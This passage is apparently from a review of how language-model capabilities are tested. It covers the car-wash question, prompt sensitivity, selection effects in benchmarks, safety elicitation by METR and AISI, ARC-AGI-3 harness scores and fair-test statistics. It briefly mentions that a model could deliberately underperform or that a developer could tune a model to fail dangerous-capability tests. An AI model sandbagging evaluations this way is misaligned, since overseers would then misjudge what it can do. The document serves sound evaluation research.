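Even the corrected comparison is imprecise. Each person answered once, so 71.5% is the share of people who got the question right, while GPT-5's 7 out of 10 is how often one model got it right across repeated runs. Ten runs are also too few to rank a model against the human figure, because even a perfect ten is consistent with an underlying success rate of 69%. The human result does show that a wrong answer to this question is weak evidence of missing knowledge. Nearly three in ten people answered wrongly, and almost all of them must have known that a car has to be at the car wash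 to be washed there.

### What Jo added to the question

Jo's interest began with InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews. It had answered "drive" when ordinary chatbots answered "walk". Its instructions to the model had several parts, and Jo wanted to know which one had led it to answer "drive".

One candidate was STAR, a method that job applicants use to structure their answers by describing the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order. Jo tested the parts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had failed all ten of Opper's runs, and ran each combination 20 times at a temperature of 0.7. The distance was 100 meters instead of 50, which does not change the answer.

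Jo left the rest of the question unchanged, so none of the additions was a paraphrase. The facts about the car were a hint. STAR was also a hint in the broad sense used here, but it is a method for approaching any question and adds no information about this one. This kind of hint can be called a "reasoning aid".

| Added before the question | Kind of change | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0 of 20 |
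| The role of an expert adviser who thinks carefully | Weak reasoning aid | 0 of 20 |
| The role, plus facts about the user and the car | Hint | 6 of 20 |
| The role, plus STAR | Reasoning aid | 17 of 20 |
| The role, STAR and the facts | Both | 19 of 20 |
| All of these, plus notes on why the car needed washing | Both | 20 of 20 |

The facts included that the user was at home and her Honda Civic was parked in the driveway. This helps to answer a common defense of the models, that they might have interpreted the question to mean the car was already at the car wash. If that misunderstanding had been the main cause of the failures, stating the car's location should have fixed most of them, but Sonnet 4.5 still failed 14 of 20 runs.

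STAR worked much better, even though it supplied no facts. Jo attributes this to the "task" step, in which the model has to write down what needs to be done. In all 17 successes, the model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it had focused on the person. After a sentence about moving the car, "drive" is the natural continuation, much as written steps led to the right sums in the experiments by Wei and colleagues.

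The experiment is good evidence that Sonnet 4.5 could answer this question. Wunderlich had concluded that the right answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 models that never gave it. Ten failures under one prompt couldn't have shown that, and it is wrong for at least one of the models.

Jo's conclusions about the smaller effects are less certain. The paper attributes a gain of 10 percentage points to adding the facts to STAR and another 5 to adding the final notes, but these gains amount to two more successful runs and one more, respectively. If neither addition had any effect, a gap as large as the one between 17 and 20 successes would still occur about 23% of the time.

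After each failure, Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked. Sonnet 4.5 then corrected itself in 95% of the failures on prompts with no added instructions, but in only two of the three failures on STAR prompts. Jo infers that a structured argument for the wrong answer is harder to give up. That may be true, but three failures are too few to establish it. The follow-up question is also a strong hint, as Jo acknowledges, because it points straight at the mistake.

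### The scoring rule

The first version of Jo's experiment gave 0% for every combination. A program searched each answer for the words "walk" and "drive", and since nearly every answer discussed both, it marked them all as ambiguous. Jo replaced it with 14 patterns that indicate a recommendation to drive and 9 that indicate one to walk. If an answer matched both kinds, one had to outnumber the other by two to one. The program also had to remove the asterisks that Claude uses for bold type, because they broke up phrases such as "should **walk**".

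The old scoring rule was clearly faulty and needed replacing. But someone who changes a scoring rule after seeing the results can unintentionally choose one that favors the expected answer. A person who didn't know which instructions had produced which answer could have checked the new rule by reading all 120 answers in an afternoon.

### The same instruction inside a product

In March, InterviewMate itself began to answer "walk". Jo's follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the short STAR prompt alone and with STAR inside the product's full instructions, which by then ran to more than 60 lines. The short prompt alone gave 20 right answers out of 20, and then 100 out of 100 in a larger check. Inside the product's instructions, STAR gave 0 out of 20 with one applicant's profile and 6 out of 20 with another's.

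The long prompt told the model to play a job applicant, to "lead with specifics", to keep most answers between 30 and 60 words and to quote exact figures from the applicant's background, so it was not a paraphrase of the short one. Jo argues that such instructions make the model give its conclusion before its reasons, which defeats the purpose of STAR. In one trial the answer opened with "Short answer: Walk", went through the four steps, noted that the car had to be at the car wash and ended by recommending driving.

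That example is striking, but it came from a separate manual trial with a third profile. In the counted runs, the answers rarely got so far:

| Instructions | Right answers | Mentioned that the car must be there | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR in the product, first profile | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| STAR in the product, second profile | 6 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| STAR alone | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

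With the second profile, four of the six right answers did not mention the reason for driving, and five answers that mentioned it still failed. An early commitment to "walk" could produce this pattern, but so could the word limit or the role of a job applicant. Jo could have separated these explanations by removing one instruction at a time.

The experiment also did not include a run of the bare question on Sonnet 4.6, so nobody can tell how much of the perfect score came from STAR and how much from the newer model. When Opper later polled 30 models on the original question, Sonnet 4.6 answered "drive" with no reasoning aid, though only once.

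The follow-up also corrects the earlier paper. Jo could not reproduce the "drive" answer that had started the investigation, and now thinks it probably came from the applicant's profile rather than from STAR. Both studies tested only one question, on models from one company. They show that Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 could get the car wash question right under some instructions and not under others, but they don't show whether STAR helps with other questions of this kind.

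### Does the answer depend on the car?

Two of those other questions appear in *The Model Says Walk* by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026). One is about filling the tank at a gas station 50 meters away, and the other is about replacing a flat tire at a shop 80 meters away. The researchers wrote six wordings of each, and six of the car wash question, and tested seven models that anyone can download. They ended each prompt with "Final:" and read off the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" instead of sampling answers.

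Six of the seven models preferred "walk" in every wording of the car wash question, and the seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, preferred "drive" in every wording. An unlucky choice of words therefore doesn't explain why the six models failed.

Li and colleagues then varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers, and did the same with a question about going out for coffee, where walking is sensible if the shop is close. They scored each answer as

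$$s = \log P(\text{walk}) - \log P(\text{drive})$$

so that a positive score favors walking. A model that had understood the car wash question should favor driving at every distance. Instead, every model's preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way in both questions. The need to bring the car only shifted the score toward driving by a roughly constant amount. At 10 meters, two of the models had these scores:

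| Model | Coffee shop | Car wash | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −3.0 |

At the car wash, Qwen3-32B still assigned "walk" about 130 times the probability of "drive", while GPT-OSS-120B assigned "drive" about eight times the probability of "walk". Yet the car had shifted Qwen3-32B's score toward "drive" slightly more than GPT-OSS-120B's. GPT-OSS-120B answered correctly because its preference for walking was already weak, even when the destination was a coffee shop ten meters away.

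This method doesn't let a model write out its reasoning, which may lower the scores of models that rely on doing so. The method also doesn't predict what a model will write. In Opper's test, GPT-OSS-120B had to give an answer and a reason, and it chose "drive" in only 1 of 10 runs.

### Removing the reason to drive

If a model can answer "drive" just because it tends to favor that answer, a tester needs a second question to which the right answer is "walk". For example, the question could be about someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash and can leave the car at home. Harding and Sharadin's check on 23 + 34 follows the same principle.

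Li and colleagues built 100 such pairs on everyday decisions, most of which have nothing to do with cars. The two versions differ by a few words at most. In one pair, replacing "couch" with "lamp" turns an object that is too heavy to carry into one that isn't. Five people judged each version, and a pair stayed in the set only if at least four of them agreed on the best action. The researchers settled this before running any model, so they did not pick the pairs for being difficult. They then ran ten models seven times on each version:

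| | Chose the cautious action when it was needed | Chose it when it was not needed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| People | 96% | 10% |

"Cautious" here means the action that respects the hidden requirement, such as driving to the car wash. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks at the top on the first column alone, but fourth of ten when the second column is subtracted from the first, because it often chose the cautious action even when the requirement had been removed. The figures somewhat overstate how well people did, because the same judgments were used to decide which pairs to keep.

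Pairs also test reasoning aids more strictly. On an earlier set of 500 prompts, Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to list the conditions the goal requires, and the share of prompts it answered correctly in all ten runs rose from 66% to 75%. On the new pairs, the same instruction left the first column unchanged and raised the second by 5 points. GPT-5.4 had therefore become more cautious but no better at telling when caution was needed.

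Another instruction, to break the goal down into steps or resources, resembles the "task" step in STAR. It helped only one of four models, DeepSeek R1, whose score rose by 4 points. This result doesn't contradict Jo's, because Jo tested a different model on a question it always failed, but it is a reason not to expect a jump from 0 to 17 out of 20 with other models or questions.

### Questions kept because models failed them

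*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes SaliTrap, a much larger set of questions like the car wash one. In each of its 1,145 items, a user asks for help with something impossible and includes numbers that make the request look like a calculation problem. In one item, a worker has to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, and the user asks how many trips this will take and what they will cost. In another, a shopper plans to pay at a supermarket with tokens from an amusement park.

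A model passed an item if it pointed out the problem and declined to do the calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the items. GPT-5.5 passed 45.5%, and MiniMax-M2.7 came last with 8.8%.

These scores depend on how the researchers chose the items. They tried each candidate on one of four strong models and kept it only if that model failed. If the model passed, another model rewrote the item to hide the problem better, and they tested it again. They also reran the items they kept five times to exclude failures caused by random sampling.

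Such a set can't give a failure rate for everyday use. Suppose one model fails 5% of the impossible requests that people really make and another fails 50%. A tester who writes 1,000 requests and keeps only the failures ends up with 50 for the first model and 500 for the second. Each model then scores 0% on its own set, even though the second fails ten times as often, because the tester has discarded the successes that would have shown the difference.

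Models score above zero on SaliTrap because the model that failed an item during selection was usually not the one being scored, and because even the same model may answer differently on another run. How far above zero they score still depends on how hard the selection process searched, as with Ullman's altered stories. Wu and colleagues say they designed SaliTrap to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how common they are. To estimate that, they would have to sample requests that people actually make and keep all of them.

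The set also has no possible requests, so a model that objected to everything could pass every item if it named the right problem. When Wu and colleagues told GLM-5.1 to check first whether the task was physically possible, its pass rate rose from 26% to 57%. The same instruction raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's pass rate from 13% to 43%. Both gains are far too large to be chance on 1,145 items. But nobody checked whether the models had also become too cautious, as GPT-5.4 did on the pairs, and begun to object to sensible requests.

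### Knowing and still complying

Many of the failures on SaliTrap were not failures to notice. In 44% of its answers, GLM-5.1 pointed out the problem early and then worked out the plan anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 did this in 13.5% of its answers. Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked again in three ways. They warned the model that the task might be impossible, or told it outright that the question was a trap, or dropped the task and asked only whether the underlying claim was realistic. The models then passed this share of the items:

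| Model | Warned | Told it was a trap | Asked without the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.1% | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.8% | 98.9% | 96.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 90.4% | 91.3% |
| Kimi-K2 | 92.9% | 92.8% | 90.1% |

The warning and the announcement of a trap are both hints. The question without the task is a new task. It is the most informative of the three versions because it shows whether the model has the relevant knowledge when nothing distracts from it. The model showed that knowledge in more than 90% of cases.

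Wu and colleagues conclude that the task hides knowledge that the models have. That is surely right for the items they retested, but unsurprising, since they chose only items on which the model had already pointed out the problem. It would be more interesting to retest the items on which a model calculated the number of trips and never mentioned that sand runs out of a funnel. Asking about the funnel alone would show whether the model lacked the knowledge or failed to use it.

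It is also debatable whether a model has failed if it objects and then calculates anyway. A user who reads that the funnel won't hold the sand has the important information, even if a useless timetable follows.

### Newer models, the old question and new ones

By the summer of 2026, most of the strongest models got the original question right. Opper's *I need to wash my car* asked four models a question with almost the same wording and recorded one answer from each. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered "drive", and each explained that the car had to be at the car wash. Grok 4.3 answered "walk".

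Larger polls included many older and smaller models. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, 15 of 29 votes were for driving. Another Opper poll, *I Want to Wash My Car*, had 12 answers for driving and 22 for walking. The polls covered different models, so their totals can't be compared. Some individual answers had changed since February, though. Claude Opus 4.5 had failed all ten runs in the original test, but in the first of these polls it answered "drive" and gave the right reason.

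Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, suggested that the models that fail are typically small or have reasoning switched off. Opper's February results support this only in part. Grok-4-1 got 8 of 10 right with reasoning and none without it. But Sonar Reasoning Pro got none right, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an older and cheaper model, got all 10.

A right answer to the original question had also become weaker evidence, because the question was now all over the internet. Hay's colleague Marina Danilevsky said that people could no longer reproduce the failure at home because "it's been learned". Grok 4.3's answer shows that not every model had learned it. But the leak was visible in the 29-vote poll, where Sonar Pro, which searches the web before it answers, chose "drive" and cited tests in which 71.5% of people had done the same.

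New questions of the same kind are a better test, and the newer models did less well on them. Li and colleagues sorted their 100 pairs by the type of hidden requirement. The ten models chose the right action 73% of the time when something had to be physically present at the destination, as at the car wash, and 92% to 100% of the time for each of the other types. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, the models answered "drive" in 46% of runs on average.

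GPT-5.4 shows the contrast most clearly. In Opper's poll, it answered the original question correctly and explained that walking there without the car "does not accomplish that". On Li and colleagues' questions about things that had to be present, it was right in 47% of runs, about chance. Two of the ten models were nearly perfect on every type of question, so not all models of mid-2026 had this weakness. Li and colleagues did not test Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.5. Each answered the famous car wash question correctly once, but that doesn't show how they would do on the tire question.

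## Tests that look for the best a model can do

Safety testers use the weakest meaning of "can", which is success under at least one prompt. Someone checking whether a model could help a criminal break into a hospital's computers needs to know the best it can do, because the criminal will keep trying new prompts. For that purpose, Gwern Branwen was right to ask "whether any prompt works". A tester who stops after one weak prompt may report that a dangerous model is harmless.

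Suppose each attempt to get dangerous help has a 1% chance of working. A tester who makes ten attempts will see no success 90% of the time, but a criminal who makes 500 will almost certainly have at least one:

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99\%$$

This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the criminal can tell which one worked. Telling is usually easy with a break-in but much harder with advice that takes weeks to try out, so extra attempts at such advice are worth less.

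### What testers do to raise the score

Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance, and rewording the prompt is only a small part of it. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes how the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, does it. Its researchers give a model access to a command line or the internet, generate several answers and choose the best, or have several copies of the model criticize each other's work. They also run models inside an agent scaffold, software that takes a model through a long task step by step. According to AISI, research suggests that such techniques can improve performance as much as training the model with 5 to 20 times more computing power would.

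How hard testers try to get the best out of a model should depend on which users they are worried about. AISI notes that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. A test with one chat window may be enough to show what a novice could do with the model, but not what a well-funded team could.

METR (2024), a group that tests models for dangerous capabilities, published example guidelines for this work. They are meant to measure what a model could do with a plausible amount of further improvement, not just what it does as delivered. METR gives three reasons:

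- A thief, or an employee of the developer, could train the model further.
- Once a model is widely available, many users will try many approaches.
- A developer could have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while leaving most of the dangerous ability in place.

METR's testers start with some basic further training, so that the model follows instructions and uses tools properly, and give it the best available scaffold. They then read through the failures and sort them into three kinds:

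| Kind of failure | Example | What the tester may do about it in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| "Spurious" (a small fix works for almost any task) | A bug cuts off part of the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix it and rerun the task, or count the run as a success |
| "Real" (no obvious fix) | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure |
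| "Tradeoff" (a fix for this task may cause trouble in others) | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or fix it beforehand on practice tasks and leave any failures that remain |

The difference between spurious and real failures is similar to the difference between repairing a prompt and giving a hint. If a model fails because it doesn't know today's date, METR counts the failure as spurious, since adding one sentence to every prompt would fix it. If the model lacks a fact that only one task requires, the failure is real. By this rule, someone testing the car wash question could add the STAR method to every prompt, but couldn't add a reminder about the car just to the question the model got wrong.

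Counting a refusal as a success can overstate a model's capability, because a model that refuses may also be unable to do the task. Training the model a little to stop refusing and then running the task again gives better evidence, but takes more work.

### Keeping the search away from the final test

This tuning could easily produce the selection effect, so METR separates the practice tasks from the final test tasks, much as one holds out questions when choosing a prompt. Testers improve the prompts, tools and training on the practice tasks. They run the final test only after they have fixed the spurious failures and dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important if new types keep appearing. If the model does much better on the practice tasks than on the final test, they have probably overfitted their methods to the practice tasks.

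METR lets testers repair spurious failures during the final test, which leaves some room for wishful judgment. To limit this, testers must explain every run they count as a failure, and an outsider can check the explanations against the transcripts.

Successes are harder to exclude than failures. A tester who suspects that a model memorized a solution needs specific evidence, such as long passages copied from a published answer, before excluding the task. If the total score falls after reruns and exclusions, METR treats that as a sign of manipulation. These rules deliberately push the score upward, because in a safety test it is worse to miss a dangerous ability than to report one that isn't there. This upward bias makes the score unsuitable for advertising a product.

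METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation that followed them. AISI's protocol addresses some of the same problems with ordinary experimental practice. Researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot study, and keep test data out of the tuning. They also report the techniques that failed as well as those that worked, so that a colleague can tell how many were tried before one succeeded.

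### The European code of practice

The European Union's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) makes elicitation a regulatory matter for companies that sign it. The code's safety chapter covers models that could cause large-scale harm. It defines elicitation as technical work that enhances a model so that testers can accurately measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained".

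The code sets a standard of "high scientific and technical rigour" for evaluations. For example, a company can show that it meets this standard by using large enough samples, keeping test data out of training, and repeating the evaluation with stronger and weaker prompts. It can also give its elicitation techniques to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, so that others can reproduce the results. Companies have to keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model goes on the market.

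The code's references to a model in a risk assessment generally include versions with few or no safeguards. A test of the public version alone may mostly measure how well the model refuses.

The definition does not specify how much effort is enough. The phrase "can likely be attained" excludes far-fetched improvements, but two competent teams could disagree about which ones are far-fetched. The examples of good practice at least make the disagreement easier to settle, because a regulator can ask what a company tried.

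### An experiment with larger budgets

A simple way to elicit more from a model is to let it work for longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps by testing six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks from five benchmarks in programming, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each attempt could use 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, or 10 to 1,000 times the usual limits. When the text grew too long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary and continued.

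A model could also submit up to 999 answers in each attempt. In one condition, the software reported only that the answer had been saved. In the other, it reported whether the answer was right and stopped after a correct one. The researchers ran every task five times in each condition.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance by about 25% on programming tasks. Performance on mathematics and academic questions improved by about 22%, with a limit of 5 million tokens for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields. In a separate set of 71 hacking exercises, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using 10 million tokens or more. On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, raising the token limit above the usual levels brought no further improvement.

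Results with feedback need careful interpretation because a model that is told whether each answer is right can keep guessing. McFadyen and colleagues found that feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam and one of the programming benchmarks. They had removed the exam's multiple-choice questions, which would have been the easiest to guess. Such feedback is realistic in hacking, but the results without feedback are more relevant to someone with an expert question.

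The techniques were simple and the same for every benchmark, so there was little room for tuning on the test questions. A specialist could also probably have got better results from the models by adapting the techniques to one kind of task.

### How large a safety margin?

Even a thorough search can miss some of a model's abilities. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have often brought out hidden abilities in models, sometimes long after release. METR therefore asks testers to add a safety margin to the measured result and to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Testers don't have to rule out that one of a hundred untried strategies would work.

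AISI's hacking exercises show how hard it is to choose the margin. AISI measures a model's ability by its 80% time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. The best models had an estimated horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. A cautious tester who used the smaller budget and doubled the result would have reported 4 hours, less than a third of the estimate with the larger budget.

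The budget also affects estimates of progress. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. A margin based on older models may therefore be too small for new ones.

A better approach is to increase the budget until the score stops rising. If the score is still rising when the test ends, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A score that has leveled off is better evidence of the model's limit, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that a time limit or a cap on the number of steps can also make the score level off. A model may also deliberately underperform, which a low score alone can't rule out.

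AISI has judged its own elicitation by these standards. In 2026 it tested two of the strongest models of the spring, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with a simple scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI acknowledged that both choices understated what the models could do. Even so, the models succeeded on nearly all the longest tasks. Without the limit, they would have succeeded so often that AISI couldn't have calculated a time horizon. It kept the limit so it could compare these models with others.

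That was a sensible choice for tracking progress, but it makes the results poor evidence of what the models could not do. The limit used to be easier to defend. AISI explains that earlier models often got stuck quickly, so a larger budget mostly added cost.

### Learning a game without the rules

One model received two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 because of the same conflict between measuring a model's best performance and making a fair comparison. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released this benchmark, a set of simple computer games without instructions, in March 2026. Zeng, Wang and colleagues write in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the model receives a 64 by 64 grid of colored squares and a list of permitted actions at each step. It has to work out what the squares represent, what the actions do and how to win.

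The score depends on how many actions the model uses. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who completed it. A model scores 100% if it completes every level of every game without exceeding these medians. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve all of the games doesn't mean that each person solved every game, or did so efficiently.

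### What the adapted set-up changed

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the hidden games and 13.3% on the public ones. OpenAI's researchers examined its attempts and found two problems in the official software that connects a model to the games.

The software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each action. The model could still see its past moves and some short notes, but it had to work out the game again every time. The software also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model eventually lost the record of its early moves.

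OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from step to step. The other, called compaction, summarizes old parts of a long conversation instead of deleting them. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

Neither setting added information about the games, so neither was a hint. The result is strong evidence that the official set-up had hidden some of what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. But OpenAI found the problem by studying the public games, so a test on other games was still necessary.

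ARC Prize provided one in September with OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores on the hidden games for six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Set-up with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
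| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The memory features raised the score at every level, on games that OpenAI had not been able to study. They also roughly halved the tokens used on games the model solved with both set-ups, so the improvement did not come from a larger budget.

The last row suggests that something besides keeping the private reasoning also raised the score. With reasoning set to "none", the model should have had little or no reasoning to keep, yet its score still rose by more than 60 points. Better handling of long conversations may account for much of that rise, but confirming this would require results with each feature switched on separately, which ARC Prize did not publish.

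The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* used the gap to criticize OpenAI for promoting the 99.9% score as a sign of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The harness, which is the software around the model, let the model keep track of its own work but did not solve any games, so the headline goes too far. The criticism of the promotion is fair, though, and ARC Prize said that it was not claiming GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

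### ARC Prize's rules

After OpenAI published its July results, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported ARC Prize's response that official scores use one standard approach, without settings from particular companies, so that comparisons are fair. By September, ARC Prize was publishing both kinds of score. Its testing policy now allows two set-ups:

- **Standard.** Every model gets the same minimal interface and decides which notes to carry forward.
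- **Provider Adapter.** A model can use the memory features that its developer designed for it.

ARC Prize labels the two kinds of score separately because they measure different things. It argues that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard set-up. OpenAI recommends comparing models with the features that customers actually use, and that comparison is more useful to someone choosing a product. OpenAI's models also learned in training to rely on their earlier reasoning, so removing that reasoning may handicap them more than other models, even if all are tested through the same interface.

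Neither set-up normally lets a model run code or search the web, and ARC Prize has to declare any exception. It tests the models on unpublished games and asks developers to agree not to keep the data. It also compares scores on these games with scores on the public ones to look for overfitting. Each published score comes from a single run. The policy limits the cost of a run to $10,000, although the runs in the GPT-6 Astra table cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each.

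Other set-ups can raise the score much further. Zeng and colleagues built one called Schema, in which a model writes a program that simulates the game, tests it against what happens and uses it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, up from 13.3% with the official set-up and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings.

Part of that gain may be a selection effect. Whenever GPT-5.6 Sol scored below 80 on a game, the researchers ran the game again at a higher level of reasoning and kept the better score. They used the same rule with two Claude models, rerunning Opus 4.8's weak games with the stronger Fable 5, and reached about 99%. These results show what the whole system can achieve when its scores determine which games it repeats. A system that gets only one attempt at a new game would probably score somewhat lower.

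### Which model did better in November?

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 using a provider adapter (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). It scored 70.3% with the standard set-up, according to an ARC Prize statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard set-up (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

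It would be easy to compare 100% with 79% and conclude that OpenAI's model was 21 points ahead. But ARC Prize's *Results* also lists a score of 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. The table doesn't say which set-up produced it, but since the standard score was 79%, it was probably a provider adapter. The comparison then looks very different:

| | Standard set-up | Developer's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
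| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.72% (probably) |

Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 9 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra when both used the same minimal interface. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 2 points higher when each model used its own developer's features. The 2-point lead means little, because GPT-6 Astra's scores with the adapter had varied by 3 points between levels of reasoning effort, and more effort did not reliably raise the score. The 9-point lead is more substantial, but it also comes from single runs.

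The score of 100% is better evidence of whether GPT-6.2 Astra can learn unfamiliar games of this kind. With OpenAI's memory features, the model completed every game in no more actions than the human baseline, so the standard score of 70.3% can't show that the remaining games were beyond it.

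## What a fair test requires

In many of the earlier cases, testers waited until they had seen a model's answers to decide which questions to keep, which wording to count or how to score. In a fair test, they make these decisions beforehand. The test can be small, but readers need to be able to tell how much the score depended on luck and on the testers' choices.

### The steps in order

1. State the claim. Decide whether it is about success under some wording, under most wordings or under every reasonable one, because this can change which model looks better. *State of What Art?* (2024) compares models under many paraphrased instructions. On a benchmark of simple language tasks, models based on LLaMA matched models based on T5 under the best instructions, but did worse on average because they failed with many paraphrases.
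2. Write a recipe for the questions, and draw them from it before running any model. Someone who keeps only the questions that a model fails can't estimate how often it fails. The recipe should also produce questions that a model using a shortcut would get wrong.
3. Ask people to answer the questions, and remove any on which careful people disagree. Do this before the test, because a tester who looks for ambiguity only after failures will raise the score.
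4. Fix the scoring rule, and check it by hand on practice answers. If a language model does the scoring, its temperature matters. In the tests by Subasic and colleagues, agreement between repeated gradings with identical instructions was 0.89 at almost zero temperature but only 0.39 at 0.7.
5. Develop the prompts on one set of questions and test them on another. Skipping this is "one of the most common and consequential mistakes", according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union.
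6. Use several paraphrases and several runs, and have people confirm that the paraphrases mean the same. The researchers behind *State of What Art?* saw no need for manual checks. That may be safe for an average, but faulty paraphrases can distort all-wordings accuracy, as they probably did for Faghih and colleagues.
7. Count and report every attempt, including discarded prompts and reruns. Readers can't estimate the selection effect without this number.
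8. Give competing models equal effort, meaning the same practice questions, the same number of drafts and the same budget. They don't always need the same prompt, since a wording that suits one model may not suit another.
9. Publish the prompts, the scoring rule and the answers, so that others can repeat the test. Published questions may end up in training data, so keep some back for next time.

Safety testers want to know the best a model can do, so they need a much wider search in step 5, but they should still keep the final questions out of that search.

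### How far off the score may be

Even a careful tester may happen to pick easy questions, lucky runs or unusually helpful wordings. Suppose the tester puts each of *n* questions into each of *k* prompt templates, which are fixed wordings with a gap for the question, and runs every combination *r* times. The variance of the average score is then about

$$\frac{T}{k}+\frac{Q}{n}+\frac{W}{nk}+\frac{S}{nkr}$$

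- *T* is the variance between templates, since some raise or lower the score across all questions.
- *Q* is the variance between questions, since some are harder than others.
- *W* is the variance from templates that help with some questions and hurt with others.
- *S* is the variance between runs of the same prompt.

(The shorter formula in the discussion of the grizzly bear question covered only questions and runs, and used *W* for the runs.)

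The standard error is the square root of the total. Adding questions doesn't change the first term. If the templates' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, a test with one template has a 5-point error from the choice of template alone, whether it has 60 questions or 60,000. With ten templates, this error drops to 5/√10, or about 1.6 points.

The next table adds the other terms, using an assumed average accuracy of 80% and invented values of *T* = 0.0025, *Q* = 0.08, *W* = 0.03 and *S* = 0.0475. The four values add up to 0.16, the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer at that accuracy.

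| Questions | Templates | Runs | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 1 | 60 | 7.2 points |
| 60 | 1 | 10 | 600 | 6.6 points |
| 600 | 1 | 1 | 600 | 5.3 points |
| 60 | 10 | 1 | 600 | 4.1 points |
| 120 | 5 | 1 | 600 | 3.6 points |
| 600 | 10 | 1 | 6,000 | 2.0 points |

Four of these tests use 600 answers. Rerunning the same prompts helps least, and a mixture of more questions and more templates helps most.

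The best mix of questions and templates depends on how much the templates differ. If their standard deviation is 2 points instead of 5, 600 questions in one template give an error of 2.6 points, while 60 questions in ten templates give 3.9. A small pilot test can show roughly which case applies. If the claim is about only one fixed prompt, such as the instructions in a company's product, *T* and *W* no longer add separate errors, because the tester isn't generalizing to other wordings.

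### Error bars for evaluations

Miller notes that testers also misjudge their precision when they count related questions as independent. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Paraphrases create the same problem, because a test that asks 60 questions in ten wordings each still has only 60 independent questions.

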